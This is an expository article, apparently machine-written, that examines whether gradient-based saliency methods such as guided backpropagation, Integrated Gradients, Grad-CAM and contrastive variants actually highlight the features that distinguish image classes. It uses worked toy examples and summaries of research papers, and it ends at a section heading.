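# Do gradient-based saliency maps show the features that distinguish classes?

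## What saliency maps are and what "class-discriminative" means

A saliency map gives each pixel of an input picture a score that estimates how much that pixel matters to one output of a neural network. When laid over the picture as a heatmap, it should show where the evidence for the network's answer lies. Many saliency maps are computed from gradients, which training algorithms also use to adjust a network's weights. These maps take little computation, and the simplest need only one backward pass through the network. Researchers apply them mostly to image classifiers, but also to agents trained by reinforcement learning, whose outputs are scores for actions instead of classes. Researchers often call the highlighted pixels "discriminative", meaning roughly that they set the chosen class apart from the others. They disagree about whether the pixels do this, partly because the methods differ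 and partly because they use the word in several senses.

### The classifier and the input gradient

The classifiers at issue are mostly convolutional networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the standard design. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters across its input, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), then replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many layers finish with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the feature map. Several such layers are followed by fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The last fully connected layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each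 class.

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum, so logits of 5 and 3 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to both logits does not change the probabilities, so a feature that raises every logit by the same amount has no effect on which class the model predicts.

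*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranks the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the logit of one class. In a linear model, the logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function (the first-order Taylor expansion) approximates it near any one photograph. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels, which together make up the input gradient. Where a derivative is large, a small change to the pixel would move the logit a lot, and Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object. To draw the map, they took the absolute value of each derivative and, in colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel.

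Their network had learned 1,000 ImageNet classes from 1.2 million labelled photographs, without labels for where the objects were. They used its saliency maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, with a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winning entry, which could train on object locations, had an error of 29.9%. So the gradient carries some information about location, although the boxes also depended partly on a colour-segmentation step that extended the highlighted spots over the rest of the object.

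When Simonyan and colleagues generated artificial images to show what a class looks like to the network, they maximised the class's logit rather than its softmax probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. They used the logit for their saliency maps too, so each map measures support for one class without comparing it with other classes.

### Three backward rules at a ReLU

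Backpropagation computes the gradient from the logit back to the pixels. At each unit, it passes back a signal that measures how the logit would respond to a change in that unit. At a convolution, the signal spreads back through the filter weights, and at a max-pooling step it goes only to the position that held the maximum. Simonyan and colleagues showed that Zeiler and Fergus's DeconvNet does the same at both steps. Backpropagation, DeconvNet and a third method, guided backpropagation, each treat the ReLU differently.

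Suppose three units had forward inputs of 2, −1 and 3, and receive signals of −1, 4 and 2 from the layer above.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Arriving signal | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Input gradient passes | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| DeconvNet passes | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation passes | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The input gradient is an ordinary derivative. Unit 2 had a negative input, so its output was zero and would stay zero after a tiny change, which means the gradient passes no signal back through it. DeconvNet ignores the forward input and drops every negative backward signal. Guided backpropagation keeps a backward signal only if the unit was active and the signal is positive.

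Unit 1 was active and counts against the class, since raising it would lower the logit. The input gradient keeps that negative evidence, while DeconvNet and guided backpropagation delete it. DeconvNet also passes a signal of 4 through unit 2, which contributed nothing to the output for this image. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), who introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*, acknowledge that neither their method nor DeconvNet computes a true gradient, and they call the result "imputed". Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, point out that both modified rules reduce to the input gradient in a linear model, which has no ReLUs.

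Both modified rules were developed for purposes other than explaining why a network prefers one class to another. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see which patterns excite a given feature map in the middle of a network. They ran an image forward, set every activation in a layer to zero except one, and sent that one back to the pixels through repeated unpooling, rectifying and filtering. Unpooling puts each value back where the maximum had been, using a record of those positions (the "switches"). The rectifying step is the backward ReLU in the table. They included it because feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so they thought a reconstruction of them should not be either. The tool worked for its original purpose, as its pictures exposed faults in the first two layers of an earlier network. Classification improved when Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels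 and moved them in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4.

Springenberg and colleagues had trained a network without max-pooling, so DeconvNet had no switches to use and failed to produce recognisable structure for the higher layers. Their alternative, guided backpropagation, gets its image-specific information from the pattern of active ReLUs. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) ran several methods on the same photographs in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* and judged guided backpropagation's pictures the sharpest. But Nie and colleagues found that these pictures hardly change when a different class is selected, so their sharpness doesn't show that they are class-discriminative.

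Both founding papers nevertheless use the word "discriminative". Zeiler and Fergus argue that because the network learned by discriminating between classes, their projections "implicitly show which parts of the input image are discriminative". Springenberg and colleagues treat the part of an image that most strongly activates a neuron as the most discriminative part for that neuron. This does not follow, because a network trained to tell classes apart can still learn features that several classes share, and such a feature may increase a class's logit more than anything else in the image.

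### SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients

Later methods kept the true gradient and tried to fix particular faults in it. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) addressed the speckled look of input gradients. They found that the derivative at a single pixel can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. They proposed averaging the gradients over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well in their examples, and using more than 50 copies gave little visible improvement.

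Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains that the product is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the pixel were set to zero. In a linear model, the product is the pixel's exact contribution to the score. A pixel with value zero always gets zero in the map, even if it matters to the network. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, the ball stays dark in the map however much the network relies on it.

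Integrated Gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), addresses saturation. The paper's example is the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the whole output. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline (for photographs, usually a black image) to the input, then multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property known as completeness. The method is closely related to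 gradient times input, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves conditions under which these two and a pair of similar methods are equivalent or approximately so.

Noise and saturation are real defects, but mending them does not by itself bring the other classes into the calculation.

### Three meanings of "class-discriminative"

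The literature applies the word to three different properties.

A saliency method is class-sensitive if its map changes with the class being explained. We can test this on a single photograph by comparing the map for the "tabby cat" logit with the map for another logit. This is what Nie and colleagues mean by class-sensitive visualisations.

Class localisation means that, in a picture with several objects, the map highlights the object of the class in question. Smilkov and colleagues call this "discriminativity". They say that in a photograph of a monkey and a spoon, the explanation for "monkey" should concentrate on the monkey and the explanation for "spoon" on the spoon.

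Predictive relevance means that the highest-ranked pixels carry more information about the label than the lowest-ranked ones. One way to test this is to scramble the top pixels and measure how much the class score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that scrambled images are unlike the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. Another test is to train a new network on the selected pixels and measure its accuracy.

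A map can have one of these properties and lack the others. A method that scatters dots at random, with a different scatter for each class, is perfectly class-sensitive but otherwise worthless. A method that traces the outline of whatever object is in the picture, regardless of class, has no class sensitivity. It would still do well on predictive relevance in photographs with one object each, because the outline is a good clue to the label. A map can also do well on predictive relevance and poorly on localisation, because the evidence need not lie on the object. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' photographs, of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf. If the network does use the leaf as a clue, a map that correctly highlights it scores lower on any test that measures the share of highlighting inside a box around the butterfly.

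Confusing the senses of "class-discriminative" has produced at least one apparent contradiction. Nie and colleagues report that the input gradient is very sensitive to the choice of class. In the same year, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, listed the plain gradient among the methods whose maps are "non-discriminative". They object that such maps highlight any recognisable foreground object, whichever class is chosen. They attribute this to the pattern of active ReLUs and the max-pooling switches. The photograph determines both, so they are the same for every class.

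The two claims are compatible. The derivatives inside a dog's outline can all change sign and size from one class to the next while the map still highlights the dog as a whole. Gu and colleagues' evidence for the gradient is also indirect. They cite earlier work on the gradient, but they examined layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides a class's score among the units of each layer down to the pixels. On three standard networks, the LRP maps for the top three classes were almost identical, and so were the maps for ten classes picked at random. Their explanation is weaker for the gradient than for LRP, because the active ReLUs determine only which units can carry a signal, not its sign or strength.

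### Fur and whiskers

A small linear model shows why a correct gradient can still miss what separates two classes. Suppose a classifier measures three features, each either present (1) or absent (0), and computes

cat logit = 3 × fur + 2 × whiskers

dog logit = 3 × fur + 2 × floppy ears

The photograph shows a cat with fur, whiskers and no floppy ears. The cat logit is 5, the dog logit is 3, and the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.88.

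| | Fur | Whiskers | Floppy ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the cat logit | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient of the dog logit | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Cat minus dog | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The cat gradient ranks fur first and whiskers second. Removing the fur changes the logits to 2 and 0, but their difference is still 2, so the probability of "cat" stays at 0.88. Removing the whiskers instead makes both logits 3, and the probability drops to 0.5. The classifier's choice between cat and dog therefore depends on the whiskers, not the fur.

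The gradient correctly shows that the cat logit responds most to fur. The refinements don't help when applied to the logit. The model has no ReLU, so the three backward rules give the same result. Its slope is the same everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns the same numbers, and gradient times input and Integrated Gradients (from a baseline of zeros) both give 3, 2 and 0.

This map counts as class-sensitive because the entries for whiskers and floppy ears change between cat and dog, even though fur ranks first for both. It would do badly at localisation. If the fur score responds to fur anywhere in the picture, a dog sitting beside a cat also raises the cat logit, and the cat map highlights both animals. Fur's predictive relevance depends on the other classes in the dataset. Fur carries no information about the label if the only classes are cats and dogs, but it becomes informative if cars are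 a third class, because it rules them out.

Something similar happens with real classes. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) reports that separate explanations of the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky, two breeds of sled dog, looked almost indistinguishable. Those explanations were sets of prototypes, not saliency maps, but they shared the weakness of describing each class by itself.

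The obvious remedy is to subtract one class's map from another's. Gu and colleagues observed that pixels on salient edges always score highly in LRP maps, whether or not they are discriminative, and built a second map for an artificial opposite of the class ("non-zebra" for "zebra"). Subtracting the second map from the first cancels the parts they share. In *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), Wang and Wang proposed a contrastive explanation that subtracts the maps of all other classes from the map of the chosen class. Each subtracted map is weighted by its class's softmax share among the rivals, so the closest competitor counts most. If the toy model had a third output, car logit = 4 × wheels, which is 0 for this photograph, the weights would be 0.95 for dog and 0.05 for car. Fur would fall from 3 to 0.14, whiskers would stay at 2 and floppy ears would get −1.9. Fur would keep a small positive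 score because it still helps distinguish the chosen class from "car".

Differentiating the softmax probability instead of the logit also gives this weighted contrast, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every pixel. If p is the probability of the chosen class, that factor is p(1 − p). *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a matching result for Grad-CAM, a coarser method that works on the feature maps of a late layer. The choice of output can thus matter more than the choice of method. In the two-class model, Integrated Gradients ranks fur highest when applied to the cat logit, but gives fur a score of 0 and whiskers a score of 0.38 when applied to the cat probability.

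Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments. Using nine networks trained on ImageNet, they changed the pixels of each image in the direction a map gave, by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Following the logit gradient raised the logit, while following the weighted contrast, or the simple difference between the chosen class and its strongest rival, raised the probability and the accuracy. Part of this is true by construction, since moving along the gradient of a quantity should increase it.

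In a more informative second experiment, Eriksson and colleagues used a network trained to recognise bird species and selected photographs for which its second choice had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions that a Grad-CAM map marked as favouring the second choice and blurred the rest. The second choice's average share of the top two species' combined probability was 0.29 before blurring, 0.46 after blurring with the logit map, and 0.76 with the contrastive map. Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to unnatural images also applies to these blurred photographs, but it applies to both maps, and the difference between their results is large.

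Most methods still use the logit. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for using the softmax score, except with methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM. Softmax gradients can vanish because they include the factor p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 when a network is 99.9% sure of its answer and shrinks the whole map towards zero.

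## Asking about a different class for the same photograph

Nie and colleagues tested class sensitivity with a photograph of a tabby cat and VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They computed maps for the highest logit and for several logits picked at random. The input gradient gave a noisy map that changed greatly from one logit to the next. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation gave much clearer pictures of the cat. DeconvNet added a texture-like pattern and guided backpropagation removed part of the background, but both pictures stayed almost the same across the logits they tested.

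They repeated the comparison on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they picked two logits at random and measured the L2 distance between their maps (the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels). The average distance was much larger for the input gradient than for DeconvNet or guided backpropagation. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for DeconvNet than for guided backpropagation. Pictures from a second network, ResNet-50, showed much the same behaviour, with some extra grid-like texture.

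Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda, too slightly for a person to notice, so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The input gradient changed a lot, while the other two maps hardly changed. This is weaker evidence that the gradient depends on the class, because Smilkov and colleagues found that input gradients can change sharply between two images that look identical. A fair comparison would need a second alteration of the same size that left the prediction as "panda".

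### ReLU masks and pooling switches

Nie and colleagues credit Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), among others, with noticing the problem earlier. *Salient deconvolutional networks*, the 2016 paper, treats all three methods as networks run backwards. Each backward network takes as input the choice of output unit, such as the logit for "tabby", and a record of the forward pass. This record contains the pooling switches and, except in DeconvNet, the ReLU masks, which mark the active units.

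Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how much a saliency map depends on the unit it is computed for. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet network, and kept the record of that forward pass fixed. Then they ran each method backwards from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. The resulting maps barely differed, especially when the backward pass started from the logits, so the forward record largely determined the picture.

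The masks and switches contain much of the information in the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct an image from AlexNet's output together with the masks, the switches or both. Using both gave an error 46% lower than using the masks alone and 15% lower than using the switches alone. A method that reuses the masks and switches can therefore draw a recognisable object without any information about which class it is meant to explain.

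Mahendran and Vedaldi found the same lack of selectivity in the input gradient, which seems to contradict Nie and colleagues, who cite them in support of the opposite claim. This apparent conflict has the same explanation as the one with Gu and colleagues. Mahendran and Vedaldi looked at where the map was bright, while the L2 distance counts every change at every pixel.

A segmentation experiment by Mahendran and Vedaldi supports this reading. They computed maps for the top logit on 4,276 photographs and used a standard segmentation tool to turn each map into an outline of the foreground object. With AlexNet, the outlines from the input gradient overlapped the true ones by 57.1% on average (the shared area divided by the combined area). Guided backpropagation's rule reached 55.6% and DeconvNet 48.3%, while a fixed blob that didn't depend on the photograph reached 46.3%. The photographs came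 from 445 categories, and only 215 of these were among the 1,000 classes the network had learned, so the gradient was also finding objects that had no matching logit.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Nie and colleagues explain the clear, unchanging pictures with a calculation on a small network with random weights. This network has learned nothing about cats, so anything recognisable in its maps must come from the photograph and the backward rule.

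The network has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. (The authors count the input as a layer and call it a three-layer network.) The filters act on small overlapping patches of the image. If yⱼ is the j-th patch, wᵢ the i-th filter, and Vᵢⱼₖ the weight from filter i at patch j to the logit of class k, then the logit is

fₖ(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼₖ ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ)

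The product wᵢ · yⱼ is positive when the filter resembles the patch and negative when it resembles the patch with its signs flipped. All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

Each method builds its map by adding up copies of the filters at every patch, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on Vᵢⱼₖ. The input gradient and guided backpropagation include only the filters that are active on the patch, and DeconvNet and guided backpropagation set negative coefficients to zero. The averages over the random weights are as follows, where uⱼ is the patch yⱼ scaled to length 1.

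| | Average coefficient | Average filter included | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | (c/√2π) uⱼ | 0 |
| DeconvNet | c/√2π | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | c/√2π | (c/√2π) uⱼ | (c²/2π) uⱼ |

Random weights are negative as often as they are positive, so the plain coefficient averages zero. The backward ReLU removes the negative half and leaves a positive average of about 0.4c. The filters point in every direction equally, so they also average zero when all of them are included. The active filters, however, all have a positive dot product with the patch. Their components perpendicular to the patch cancel, so their average points along the patch. Only guided backpropagation both removes the negative coefficients and uses only the active filters, so only its average contribution is nonzero.

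As N grows, the sum of these average contributions grows in proportion to N, while the random deviations grow only in proportion to √N. With enough filters, guided backpropagation puts a copy of each patch back where it came from, and the overlapping copies add up to the photograph. Nie and colleagues state this as their first theorem, s(x) ≈ x, where s is the rescaled map. The approximation doesn't depend on the class k, because ReLU(Vᵢⱼₖ) has the same average for every class. Their second theorem covers the input gradient and DeconvNet, which retain only the deviations. By the central limit theorem these are approximately normal, so both maps look like random noise.

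The first theorem also assumes that all patches have about the same length. Each patch enters the sum at length 1, so in a real photograph a dim patch would appear in the map as strongly as a bright one. The map is therefore more like a copy of the photograph with its brightness evened out than an exact copy.

A patch of two pixels with values (1, 0) illustrates the effect. Suppose there are eight filters of length 1, at angles of ±22.5°, ±67.5°, ±112.5° and ±157.5° from the patch. The four at ±22.5° and ±67.5° are active. Class A has a weight of +1 on the filters at 22.5° and −67.5° and −1 on the other two active ones, and class B has the opposite weights. The input gradient reverses completely, from (0, −1.08) for A to (0, 1.08) for B. Guided backpropagation gives (1.31, −0.54) for A and (1.31, 0.54) for B. Both results are mostly the patch, plus a smaller part that depends on the class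 and shrinks relative to the patch as the number of filters grows.

The number of filters needed depends on their size. Nie and colleagues derive an upper bound on the order of p/ε², leaving out some other factors, where p is the number of values in a filter and ε is the tolerated error. A 3×3 filter with three colour channels has 27 values, so the bound for an error of 0.1 is a few thousand filters. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit takes in the whole image. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the same formula gives about 15 million units.

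Their experiments supported this. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7×7 pixels, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the input gradient and DeconvNet produced noise. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. When the researchers shrank the image to 64×64 pixels and used 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network's guided map was still worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters. The clear pictures therefore depend on both the small filters and the backward ReLU.

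### Max-pooling, deeper networks and trained weights

The second theorem groups DeconvNet with the input gradient, but on the trained VGG-16 DeconvNet behaved like guided backpropagation. Max-pooling accounts for the difference. Samek, Binder and colleagues had pointed out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) that, apart from the classifier's output, DeconvNet receives information about the individual image only through the pooling switches. They argued that without pooling, the method shows average features instead of explaining one image.

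In Nie and colleagues' calculation, pooling restores the selection of active filters that DeconvNet omits. The largest value in a neighbourhood is nearly always positive, so a signal that follows the switches back to it nearly always reaches an active unit. DeconvNet's formula then has the same form as guided backpropagation's. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to the random network, its DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognisable picture.

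The approximation is rougher here because Nie and colleagues assume that pooling selects a unit if and only if it is active. If four neighbouring units were each independently active with probability one half, at least one would be active 15 times in 16, so pooling would usually select an active unit. But on average two of the four would be active, and pooling would keep only one. Adding more filters does not remove this mismatch, which Nie and colleagues suggest may cause DeconvNet's texture-like pattern.

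For deeper random networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the signal arriving at the first convolutional layer is still approximately independent normal noise with mean zero. It can then replace Vᵢⱼₖ in the small network's calculation, and the rest stays the same. They assume that each ReLU mask is independent of any single weight, which is reasonable when the layers are wide. In a random VGG-16, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the photograph in fine detail, while the input gradient gave noise.

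The proof does not apply to trained weights. Trained filters do not point equally in all directions, and many in the first layer respond to edges. Patches without edges activate few of these filters and disappear from the map, and later layers remove more patches. This would explain why the trained network's guided map lacks some of the background, and why Nie and colleagues call the image recovery "partial".

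It does not yet explain why the map is the same for every class. To explain that, the paper plots a histogram of the weights leading into each of two randomly chosen units in the first fully connected layer of the trained VGG-16. The two histograms are very similar, and the paper infers that the signal sent back from any unit in that layer draws almost the same picture. If so, changing the class only changes the proportions in which the method mixes nearly identical pictures. The inference is weak, since two units can have the same distribution of weights but assign those weights to entirely different features.

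An experiment with partly trained networks gives better support. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a given layer and left the later layers random. The guided map lost more of the background as they added trained convolutional layers, but it hardly changed when they added the trained fully connected layers, which combine the convolutional features into class scores. If random weights in those layers produce the same map, the map cannot depend much on what the layers have learned about telling classes apart. This comparison also relies on judging the maps by eye, and it is similar to the weight randomisation test.

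### Other modified backward rules

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends the first theorem from normally distributed weights to any random weights that favour no direction. The result also covers several other methods, including a variant of LRP that passes relevance back only through positive contributions. All of these methods delete terms that would make the map less aligned with the input, so each backward step aligns the signal more closely with it. Like the first theorem, the result concerns random networks with one hidden layer.

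Nie and colleagues hold that a map that recovers the image is in principle unrelated to the network's decision. Zheng and colleagues instead regard it as showing the input information that the network uses to decide, because only the weights of active units contribute to it. Both descriptions fit the partly trained VGG-16, where the convolutional layers determine which patches remain in the map. But information that a network uses for every class does not explain why it chose one of them, and the two papers do not conflict on that point.

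Gu and colleagues blamed the ReLU masks and pooling switches for LRP maps ignoring the class, but *When Explanations Lie* (2019) rejects that explanation. As Zheng and colleagues summarise its argument, the LRP variant multiplies the signal by a non-negative matrix at each layer, and a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, whose output always points in the same direction. For example, five multiplications by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turn (1, 0) into (122, 121) and (0, 1) into (121, 122). If the two starting vectors stood for two classes, their maps would be almost indistinguishable. This argument does not carry over directly to guided backpropagation, which uses the filters' negative weights as well as their positive ones.

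### Noise also changes with the class

A saliency map that keeps its signs must change with the class to show why a network answered "tabby" instead of "busby". This class sensitivity is not necessary for maps drawn from absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues drew theirs. In the fur-and-whiskers model, the contrastive maps for cat against dog and dog against cat are exact opposites, so their absolute values are identical.

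The condition is far from sufficient, since randomly scattered dots would also meet it. So would the input gradient of a random network, because Nie and colleagues' second theorem implies that its maps for two logits are nearly independent noise. Their measurements also show this, since the input gradient had by far the largest L2 distance in both the untrained and the trained VGG-16.

Noise maps can be farther apart than correct maps. Two independent noise maps, each scaled to length 1, are about 1.41 apart when they have many pixels. After the same scaling, the correct gradients of the cat and dog logits in the fur-and-whiskers model are only 0.78 apart, because both contain fur. A small distance is therefore evidence that a method does not explain class differences well, but a large distance does not show whether the changes are related to the evidence in the photograph.

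### The likeliest class against the least likely

In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) measured how similar a photograph's saliency maps are for two different classes. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and computed one map for the class that VGG-16 ranked most likely and another for the class it ranked least likely. For one photograph, these classes were Cardigan Welsh corgi and black widow spider. Their score is the Spearman correlation between the two maps, which compares how the maps rank the pixels. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if they are reversed and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers wanted a score near 0 because they reasoned that the least likely class is absent from the photograph, so its map should be uninformative.

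Rebuffi and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation, which shares its backward rule with a variant of LRP, scored close to 1 at every layer they tested. The contrastive version of excitation backpropagation came closest to 0. Grad-CAM, gradient times activation, and a version of the gradient that sums signed values across channels all had negative scores. The researchers explain that the network has learned to count evidence for one class against the other.

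If that is right, a negative score is not necessarily a fault. A corgi's face may be evidence against "black widow spider", and a correct signed map would then reverse sign there. Random maps would also score zero, so this metric shares the weakness of the L2 distance. It is most useful for identifying failures such as guided backpropagation's.

Rebuffi and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call meta-saliency and which works with any of these methods. Before drawing the map for a class, they adjust the network's weights by one small training step towards that class:

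θ′ = θ − 2ε∇ℓ(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, ℓ for the training loss when the chosen class counts as the correct answer, and ε for a small step size (0.001 in the paper's test). The method then computes the map on the adjusted network. The formula comes from asking which gradient would reduce the loss after a training step of size ε. The exact answer contains second derivatives, but approximating these by the difference between two ordinary gradients makes most terms cancel, leaving only the gradient at θ′. The procedure requires one extra forward and backward pass.

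Meta-saliency weakened the correlation, and so improved the score, for nearly all the methods. This is probably because the training step changes the network's weights much more for one class than for the other. If the network already assigns a high probability to "corgi", training it on that label hardly changes the weights. Training it on "black widow spider" produces a large loss and a much larger change. Rebuffi and colleagues expected this step to destroy the information in the map for the absent class, and in their examples that map did look more random. The better score may therefore come mostly from making the spider map more random, with little improvement in the corgi map.

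### The likeliest class against the runner-up

Users more often want to know why the network ranked its answer above a close second than above the least likely of 1,000 classes. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested this harder comparison. They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and dataset and kept those the network classified correctly. For each image, they computed maps for the two most likely classes and measured what share of the top 5% of pixels the maps had in common. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. This threshold is lenient, because two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by only about 5%.

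They tested Grad-CAM and four related methods, all of which weight the feature maps of a late layer and enlarge the result to the size of the image. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM passed with only one of the four networks, DenseNet-201. With ResNet-50 and VGG-19 its p-value was 1, which in this one-sided test means the overlap was clearly above half. Score-CAM did best among the existing methods, failing only with VGG-19. All four networks were convolutional, so the results may not carry over to vision transformers.

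DenseNet's good results depended on the layer. In its last convolutional layer, fewer than 20 channels (feature maps) were active for a typical class, compared with several hundred in the layers used for the other networks. When Williamson and colleagues moved to the normalisation layer just before the classifier, where nearly all channels are active, Grad-CAM and three of its relatives failed, and only Score-CAM passed. Rebuffi and colleagues had given one reason Grad-CAM is vulnerable to the choice of layer. It averages the gradient over all positions, so every position gets the same channel weights. If a channel responds to both cats and dogs, the map will highlight both.

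Williamson and colleagues' own method, CASE, passed with all four networks and in both DenseNet layers. It takes the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the feature maps and removes the part that points in the same direction as the average gradient of the three classes the network most often confuses with it. This is milder than subtracting the whole average gradient. In the fur-and-whiskers model, with "dog" as the only rival, CASE lowers fur from 3 to 0.92, leaves whiskers at 2 and gives floppy ears −1.38, so whiskers now rank first but some of the shared feature, fur, remains.

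Maps that differed more between classes did not highlight more influential pixels. When Williamson and colleagues removed the 5% of pixels each method ranked highest, ResNet-50's confidence in its answer fell by an average of 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, a difference that chance could easily explain. With VGG-19, the drop was 0.132 for CASE and significantly larger for two methods that had failed the overlap test, LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147). The researchers suggest that removing strong features shared by several classes can lower the network's confidence more than removing the features that set one class apart.

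## Pictures with two or more objects

Most photographs in the comparisons so far had one main object, so it was hard to say how different the maps for two classes should be. When a photograph has two objects, each class's map should fall on its own object. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) begin with a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. Guided backpropagation shows both animals in detail, and its maps for the two classes are nearly identical. Their own method, Grad-CAM, produces a blurry patch that covers the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". They use "class-discriminative" to mean this kind of class localisation.

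### From class activation mapping to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a set of feature maps. The network averages each feature map over all positions, a step known as global average pooling, and each logit is a weighted sum of these averages. If Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of feature map k at position (i, j), Z the number of positions and wₖᶜ the weight of feature map k for class c, then

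logit of c = Σₖ wₖᶜ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

The logit is the same whichever sum is taken first. CAM takes the weighted sum first, which gives one number for each position, Σₖ wₖᶜ Aᵏᵢⱼ. These numbers form the saliency map, and their average is the logit.

In a 2×2 version of the fur-and-whiskers model, a cat is at the top left, a dog is at the bottom right and the other two positions are empty. The fur map is 1 on both animals, the whiskers map is 1 on the cat, and the floppy-ears map is 1 on the dog. The cat logit's weights for these maps are 3, 2 and 0, so CAM gives the cat's position 5 and the dog's position 3, and the cat map highlights both animals. If the network had instead learned a weight of −4 for floppy ears, the dog's position would get 3 − 4 = −1.

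CAM does not work on VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers after its feature maps. Replacing those layers and retraining the network raised its top-1 classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%. Grad-CAM leaves the network as it is and gets the weights from gradients, in three steps:

1. Compute the derivative of the class's logit with respect to every value in the feature maps.
2. Average the derivatives over each feature map to get its weight, αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where yᶜ is the logit.
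3. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and apply a ReLU: map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ).

In the example with negative evidence, the logit averages over four positions, so each derivative is a quarter of the CAM weight. The weights are 0.75 for fur, 0.5 for whiskers and −1 for floppy ears. The cat's position gets 1.25 and the dog's gets −0.25, which the ReLU sets to 0. The two methods therefore give the same map on a network that CAM can handle, except for a constant factor and the final ReLU.

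Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative values probably belong to other classes. Without it, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object. But the ReLU removes the dog only if the network gives a dog feature a negative weight for "cat". If the weight for floppy ears were 0, the dog would still score 0.75 from its fur. Grad-CAM's localisation therefore depends on what the late layers have learned. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because its units respond to things like object parts and still retain their positions. They found Grad-CAM much less discriminative in earlier layers.

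### Guided Grad-CAM and the human raters

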